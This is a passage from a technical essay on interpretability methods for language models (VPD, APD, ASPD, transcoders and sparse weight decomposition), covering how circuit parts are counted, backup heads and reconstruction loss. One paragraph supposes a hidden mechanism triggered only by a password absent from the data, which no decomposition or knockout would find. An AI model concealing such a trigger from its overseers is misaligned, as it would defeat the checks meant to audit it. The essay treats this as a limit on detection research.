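The same comparison could work on a parameter decomposition, with some of the active subcomponents as the main set and the inactive ones as candidates. Removing all the active subcomponents at once would often be too crude, for the same reason that Marks and colleagues' score can miss a backup with a shared part. Researchers would have to choose smaller sets, and the method has no rule for choosing them.

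Rushing and Nanda give some reasons to think self-repair is a manageable problem. Finding a circuit requires only deciding which parts matter, not measuring each one's exact effect. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides them. Anecdotally, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to undergo self-repair. Self-repair remains a problem for borderline parts and for narrow tasks where it is nearly perfect.

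### Which inputs the data cover

Even an active set that included every backup would describe the model's behavior only on the inputs researchers had tried. Suppose a mechanism in the model responds only to a password that never appears in the data. The exact sum includes the mechanism's weights, but no active set will include the mechanism, and no knockout on the available prompts will reveal it.

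Targeted decomposition shows this dependence clearly because the researcher chooses the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the toy network with five features in two dimensions and an identity matrix in the middle. When they targeted one feature, they recovered a rank-one slice of that matrix, along the direction the feature uses. When they targeted three, they recovered the whole matrix. In the four-layer language model, decomposition on the numpy and pandas prompts produced 77 subcomponents, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full-data decomposition. One reason for the smaller count is that two mechanisms that always act together in such narrow data can merge into a single subcomponent.

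They found 1,638 subcomponents when they decomposed the model for CSS. When they ran the model with only these, its divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. It often predicted just one word, such as "the" in English and "count" in Python. These failures don't count against the decomposition as an explanation of how the model handles CSS, but it shouldn't be expected to explain anything else.

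Training on broader data can help a decomposition capture backup heads. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in some ordinary text, even when no part of the model has been removed. Training a decomposition on that text would favor giving those heads' weights their own subcomponents. On the original name prompts, though, the minimality penalty could still keep those subcomponents out of the active set.

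### How the parts combine

A list of all the relevant parts does not show how they work together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues say that VPD's attribution graphs do not explain this either. An edge records how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

For example, compare two ways in which signals $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, could meet at a nonlinear step:

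$$\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{ReLU}(a)+\text{ReLU}(b)$$

In both cases, multiplying each signal by its gradient gives an edge of strength 1 from a and from b, and removing either signal alone lowers the output by 1. But removing both lowers the first output by 1 and the second by 2, because the first function needs both signals together while the second adds them. The edges are identical, so we can't tell from them which function the model uses.

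A graph based on gradients can also miss edges. In the capped sum $\min(1,a+b)$, both gradients are zero when $a+b>1$, so the graph would show no influence from either mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues acknowledge that saturated attention heads cause the same kind of problem for VPD's graphs as for APD's attributions.

A preliminary study of how subcomponents interact at MLP neurons suggests that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case. The researchers suspect that the training method encourages this, since it would be hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interacted. They describe the evidence as far from definitive.

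## How few parts suffice, and how should they be counted?

An explanation with few parts is easier to read than one with many, but researchers count parts in several ways. Wang and colleagues' minimality test requires only that each head matter in some setting, so it doesn't limit a circuit's size. Sparsity is the number of parts active on a single input, dictionary size is the number needed across all inputs, and description length is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation down. Improving one of these numbers can worsen another.

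### A few general parts or many special ones

Consider a layer that passes on its two inputs unchanged. Two general parts are enough to describe it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

One part copies the first number and the other copies the second, so both are active on most inputs. Now suppose that the data consist of 1,000 inputs, each of length 1 and each pointing in a different direction. One could give every input a special part of its own. For the input (0.6, 0.8), that part is

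$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.8). Only one part is then active on each input.

To compare the full descriptions, suppose every number takes 8 bits. Each part has four numbers, so it takes 32 bits to store. For each input, we also record the strength of every active part (8 bits) and a label identifying it (1 bit if there are two parts, 10 bits if there are 1,000).

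| | Two general parts | 1,000 special parts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to describe one input | 18 | 18 |
| Bits to store all the parts | 64 | 32,000 |
| Total bits for 1,000 inputs | 18,064 | 50,000 |

The special parts halve the number of active parts but nearly triple the length of the whole description. When this happens in a trained dictionary, interpretability researchers call it feature splitting.

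But description length doesn't always favour the general parts. If the inputs pointed in only 100 directions, each label would take 7 bits and each input 15. After about a thousand inputs, the special parts would give a shorter total description. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues use description length to group subcomponents, they don't count the bits needed to store the parts, because those become negligible on a large dataset. Their measure can therefore favour narrow parts over general ones, so something else has to prevent splitting.

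### Why rank one is not simple enough

VPD has two penalties on active subcomponents. The importance penalty comes from SPD and sums $g^p$ over all causal importances $g$. During training, $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4. At the start, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, which makes training easier. By the end, the same importance adds 0.40, while an importance of 1 still adds 1, so the penalty comes closer to a count of active subcomponents.

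APD used a separate loss to keep components simple. VPD instead fixes every subcomponent at rank one, but a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\4&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

All three matrices have rank one. Suppose the first input is nonzero only in French text and the second only in computer code. A researcher would want the two pieces on the right, one for French and one for code. The importance penalty does not favor separating them, because exactly one part is active at each position whether or not they are separated.

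Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues give a larger theoretical example, in which layers only 21 neurons wide contain 64 rank-one circuits. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share the same starting or target neurons, so each group's sum also has rank one. Eight subcomponents could then describe all 64 circuits, but each subcomponent would mix eight separate functions. The researchers also saw signs of this problem in some of their own decompositions. A subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along its reading direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way.

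Their remedy is a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which a subcomponent matters:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),\qquad s_c=\sum_n g_{n,c}^{\,p}$$

Here $g_{n,c}$ is the causal importance of subcomponent $c$ at position $n$ in the text, and $N$ is the number of positions in a batch. Without the factor $1/N$, a subcomponent that matters fully at eight positions adds 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two subcomponents that each matter fully at four positions add about 19 in total. This lower total encourages training to separate the French piece from the code piece. If both pieces mattered at all eight positions, separating them would double both penalties, so they would stay together.

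The argument for the logarithm is based on description length. An error in a subcomponent's weights does damage wherever the subcomponent matters, so one that is used more often needs more precise weights, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. The researchers say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and are not confident it is the best choice. Their more basic worry is that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

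### 205 active subcomponents

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues gave VPD 9,728 subcomponents for each layer of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, or 38,912 in total. They counted a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance was above one millionth.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Active at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
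| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An average position in the text therefore uses about 2 per cent of the alive subcomponents. These 205 subcomponents are spread over 24 weight matrices, which is between eight and nine per matrix. A singular value decomposition would need up to 768 pieces for each matrix.

Two subcomponents in the second layer's attention matrices are active on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. The decomposition can therefore include general mechanisms as well as specialised ones, despite the frequency penalty.

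The figure of 205 applies to one position, and a prediction can draw on computations at many earlier positions. A ten-token prompt could use from about 205 subcomponents, if every position used the same ones, to about 2,050, if none overlapped. The two short Python prompts that Vigouroux and Sharkey studied together activated 1,708 subcomponents of this decomposition.

The count also depends on how heavily the researcher penalises importance, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe as one of the most sensitive settings in the method. Too strong a penalty gives a collapsed decomposition that reproduces the model poorly, while too weak a one leaves too many subcomponents active at once. So 205 is the number that one decomposition uses at a particular level of accuracy, not a fixed property of the language model.

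Grouping subcomponents changes the count again. If two of them are nearly always important together, a researcher can call the pair one component and report fewer parts without removing any weights. The clustering method for VPD weighs this much as APD's description length did, with a setting $\alpha$ for how much rank matters. For two equally common rank-one parts among $k$ components, merging shortens the description when

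$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the chance that one is important given that the other is. With 10,000 components and $q=0.5$, they merge if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. With $q=0.9$, the limit is about 60. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents separately.

### How well do the active subcomponents work alone?

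The number of active parts means little without a measure of what they can reproduce. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues ran the model under several kinds of mask, always without the remainder component, and measured its loss on held-out text:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
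| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The near-perfect loss of 2.72 requires every subcomponent. The 205 active subcomponents are those with importance above zero, so the corresponding loss is 2.94. Random masks give a lower loss than this because, on average, they leave even the least important subcomponents half on. Quoting 205 parts alongside a loss of 2.72 therefore understates how many parts are needed to reach that loss.

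Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training that the target model had completed when it first reached a given loss. A value of 11.8 per cent means that the 205 subcomponents predict text about as well as the target model did after roughly 12,000 of its 100,000 training steps.

These percentages fall steeply because a model learns most of what it will learn early in training. Between 8.0 and 82.4 per cent of its training, the target's loss fell by only 0.30 nats, from 3.02 to 2.72. The last 18 per cent lowered it by another 0.01. A 0.01 rise in loss therefore lowers the percentage of compute by 18 points near the end of training, but by only half a point when the loss rises from 2.94 to 2.95.

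The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 looks much smaller as a change in probability, since the right token typically keeps about 79 per cent of its original probability. Both descriptions are accurate. The loss shows that the active parts produce a usable language model, and the compute figure shows that they miss much of what the target learned later in training. Even with equal loss, the reduced model may fail on different text from the early version of the target.

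The compute figures may even be somewhat too high. The target's learning rate fell gradually during training to a tenth of its starting value, and models usually improve as the rate comes down. A model that completed such a schedule with 12 per cent of the compute would probably have a lower loss than the target had after using the same amount.

Few papers report this measure. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found one result for comparison, in which a sparse dictionary with 16 million latents recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8 to 27 per cent with partial masks while replacing matrices in every layer. The two models differ greatly in size, and the researchers note that the comparison assumes both used their training compute with similar efficiency.

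Some of the gap is a trade-off for robustness, because VPD doesn't train the active set to reproduce the output by itself. The researchers suggest that a future version could predict a cut-off for each subcomponent, which would let users choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more accurate one.

### Three ways to compare VPD with transcoders

Comparing VPD with transcoders is harder because their parts are different kinds of object. In this model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. A latent in a single-layer transcoder reads from the stream and writes back to it, so it has 1,536 weights. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP connects the stream to the neurons, so it has 3,840 weights, and VPD needs subcomponents from two matrices to describe one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder latent that writes to all four layers also has 3,840 weights.

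Suppose a transcoder uses ten latents for an MLP and VPD uses ten subcomponents for each of the MLP's two matrices. Both use ten parts per module, but per MLP, VPD uses twice as many parts, and its active parts contain five times as many weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues compared the methods under three counts: active parts per module, active parts needed to reconstruct each MLP's output, and total weights in the active parts. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. At a given sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder under all three counts.

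However, the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to match each MLP's output separately, whereas VPD was trained on the model's final predictions. A test based on prediction loss therefore favors VPD for a reason unrelated to decomposing weights. VPD's clear lead disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on final predictions, as in the earlier tests with different residual streams. With 16 latents active per layer and each transcoder reading the original residual stream, single-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

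Transcoders trained for one replacement at a time, however, raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single MLP, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four at once. VPD's figures changed much less between test conditions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that VPD is stable than that it needs fewer parts. The researchers were also testing their own method, and only on one small model.

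Having few active parts is also of little use if people can't tell what the parts do. To test this, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used intruder detection, in which a language model sees several text examples that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored much better when the researchers ignored importances of 0.1 or less, becoming about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders. According to the table of losses, ignoring those small importances raises the loss by only 0.01 nats.

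### What happens when there are more parts available

A sparse dictionary given more latents often replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones. VPD's frequency penalty generally encourages such splitting, but its random masks should prevent it where the pieces would interfere. In the layer that copies two numbers, suppose the input is (0.8, 0.6) and its special part is fully on. If a random mask also leaves the special part for (0.6, 0.8) half on, the output becomes (1.09, 0.98), which is too large and points in the wrong direction. The French and code pieces pass the same test, because the code piece contributes nothing on French text.

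To test this, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and reconstruction quality hardly changed. In both kinds of transcoder, by contrast, the number of alive latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, over a range of about 4,000 to 32,000.

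The run at the original size is the decomposition that had 9,972 alive subcomponents by the earlier definition. For this test, the researchers counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens, and this change in definition alone lowered the count by about a third. They warn that any cut-off is hard to choose because some subcomponents have very small, meaningless activations.

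In a second test, the researchers looked for the split parts directly by comparing the writing directions of parts in a small and a large decomposition. They counted two parts as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the smaller single-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in the larger one, but only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

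This second result is weaker than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match also avoids having two, and VPD runs often disagree. Even between runs of the same size, the average similarity of the best-matching writing directions was only 0.48, just below the threshold. The steady count of alive subcomponents is better evidence that extra capacity doesn't produce ever narrower parts, and the researchers saw the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model. But a steady count doesn't show that the four runs found the same 6,500 to 7,000 parts.

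### Setting the number of active parts in advance

*Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, presents a method that fixes the average number of active parts beforehand. Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) trains a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and a set of rank-one weight components at the same time. Each latent in the dictionary has its own component. When the latent is active, the component switches on, and the weight matrix's output for an input $\mathbf x$ becomes

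$$\hat{\mathbf y}=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}(\mathbf v_c^\top\mathbf x)\,\mathbf u_c$$

where $\mathbf v_c$ is the direction the component reads and $\mathbf u_c$ the direction it writes. Training tries to reproduce both the matrix's output and the residual stream. An ordinary transcoder is almost the same thing, except that it uses one direction both to decide whether a latent is active and to read the input.

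ASPD drops VPD's requirements that the components sum to the weights and that unimportant ones be removable in any combination. When the researchers added these requirements to their version of a transcoder, most of its scores got worse. Adding them to VPD had mixed effects.

They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, with an average of 32 components active per token, and scored the components by intruder detection:

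| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

They also measured how much different components overlap in the tokens they respond to. This matters for counting because ten components that respond alike may amount to one. On Gemma, the average overlap was 0.03 for ASPD and 0.44 for VPD. On GPT-2 small, it was 0.01 for both.

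The editing test removed the components that most affected chosen features in a separately trained dictionary. On Qwen, removing ASPD components for one feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ones, while removing VPD components was slightly worse than random, at 0.9 times. On Gemma, however, the transcoder version scored 4.3 and ASPD scored 2.7. The edits were far from precise even on Qwen, where the target feature changed only about 5 per cent as much as the other features did.

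The VPD results come from the researchers' own training runs, each on a single matrix. They gave the importance penalty a weight of 0.00001, whereas Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used 0.0002 for their four-layer model. VPD is especially sensitive to this weight, but the right value may differ between models, so the difference doesn't prove that the runs were badly tuned. VPD still scored close to chance on the two larger models when the researchers ignored importances of up to 0.1, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did.

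ASPD sets the number of active components per token to 32 for each matrix. The researchers decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, so about 2,300 are active per token across the model. The per-matrix figure of 32 is not comparable with VPD's 205, which covers all 24 matrices of the smaller model.

Some of these components are still broader than a researcher might want. In one of GPT-2 small's induction heads, ASPD found a component for "a token that follows a name", but none for the more specific "a token that follows John".

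### Counting connections instead of parts

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) count the individual weights inside each part. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero, $W\approx AB$. Each intermediate unit is a rank-one piece that reads from a few of the weight matrix's inputs and writes to a few of its outputs. The unit's nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ are its edges.

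Counting parts and counting edges can rank two explanations differently. A dense rank-one piece of a GPT-2 small MLP's output matrix has 3,072 reading weights and 768 writing weights, so ten such pieces have 38,400 edges. A set of 200 sparse units with 40 edges each has twenty times as many parts but only 8,000 edges, about a fifth as many.

To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones, and replace the rest with their average activations. They then look for the smallest set that preserves a given share of the task score, and for the smallest set whose removal lowers the score by a given amount. They return to Wang and colleagues' approach of finding one fixed set of parts per task, but make size an explicit measure. Because they build the sets in rank order, they may miss a smaller set that works.

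On one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, their circuits needed far fewer edges on all four tasks than those of transcoders or a modified VPD, with replacement losses within 0.001 of each other. They found the same trend in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their factorization reached a low error after a few thousand tokens of data, while the trained methods needed about a million. They could not make the original VPD accurate enough to include in the circuit comparison. Two groups have now reported trouble with VPD beyond the model its creators chose, although both were promoting alternatives.

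Counting edges gives their method a built-in advantage, since it is the only one in that comparison that makes the reading and writing vectors themselves sparse. In a control experiment, they factorized the same matrix with a singular value decomposition and with random perpendicular directions. Both factorizations reproduced the weights without error, but needed more edges than their method for the same task performance because every unit was dense.

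Fewer edges may not make a circuit easier to understand, either. In an MLP's output matrix, the reading edges start at neurons, and a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Even if a unit reads from only 20 such neurons, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Yan and colleagues inspected six prominent units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to syntax or named entities. The researchers warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

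Limiting the number of edges also creates a trade-off between matching the weights and matching the behaviour. With three quarters of the edges removed, a version fitted to the weights alone had a relative weight error of 0.366. A version fitted to the model's activations had a larger weight error, 0.415, but a smaller rise in loss, because it allocated its edges to directions the model uses.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights, about 68 per cent fewer than in the original matrices. Errors built up across the layers, and the loss was 3.90. Training the remaining weights to predict text, without adding connections, lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights and about 140 times as much data. But the extra training optimised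 the weights to predict text, not to match the original GPT-2's predictions, so the lower loss may come partly from computations that the original model never performed.
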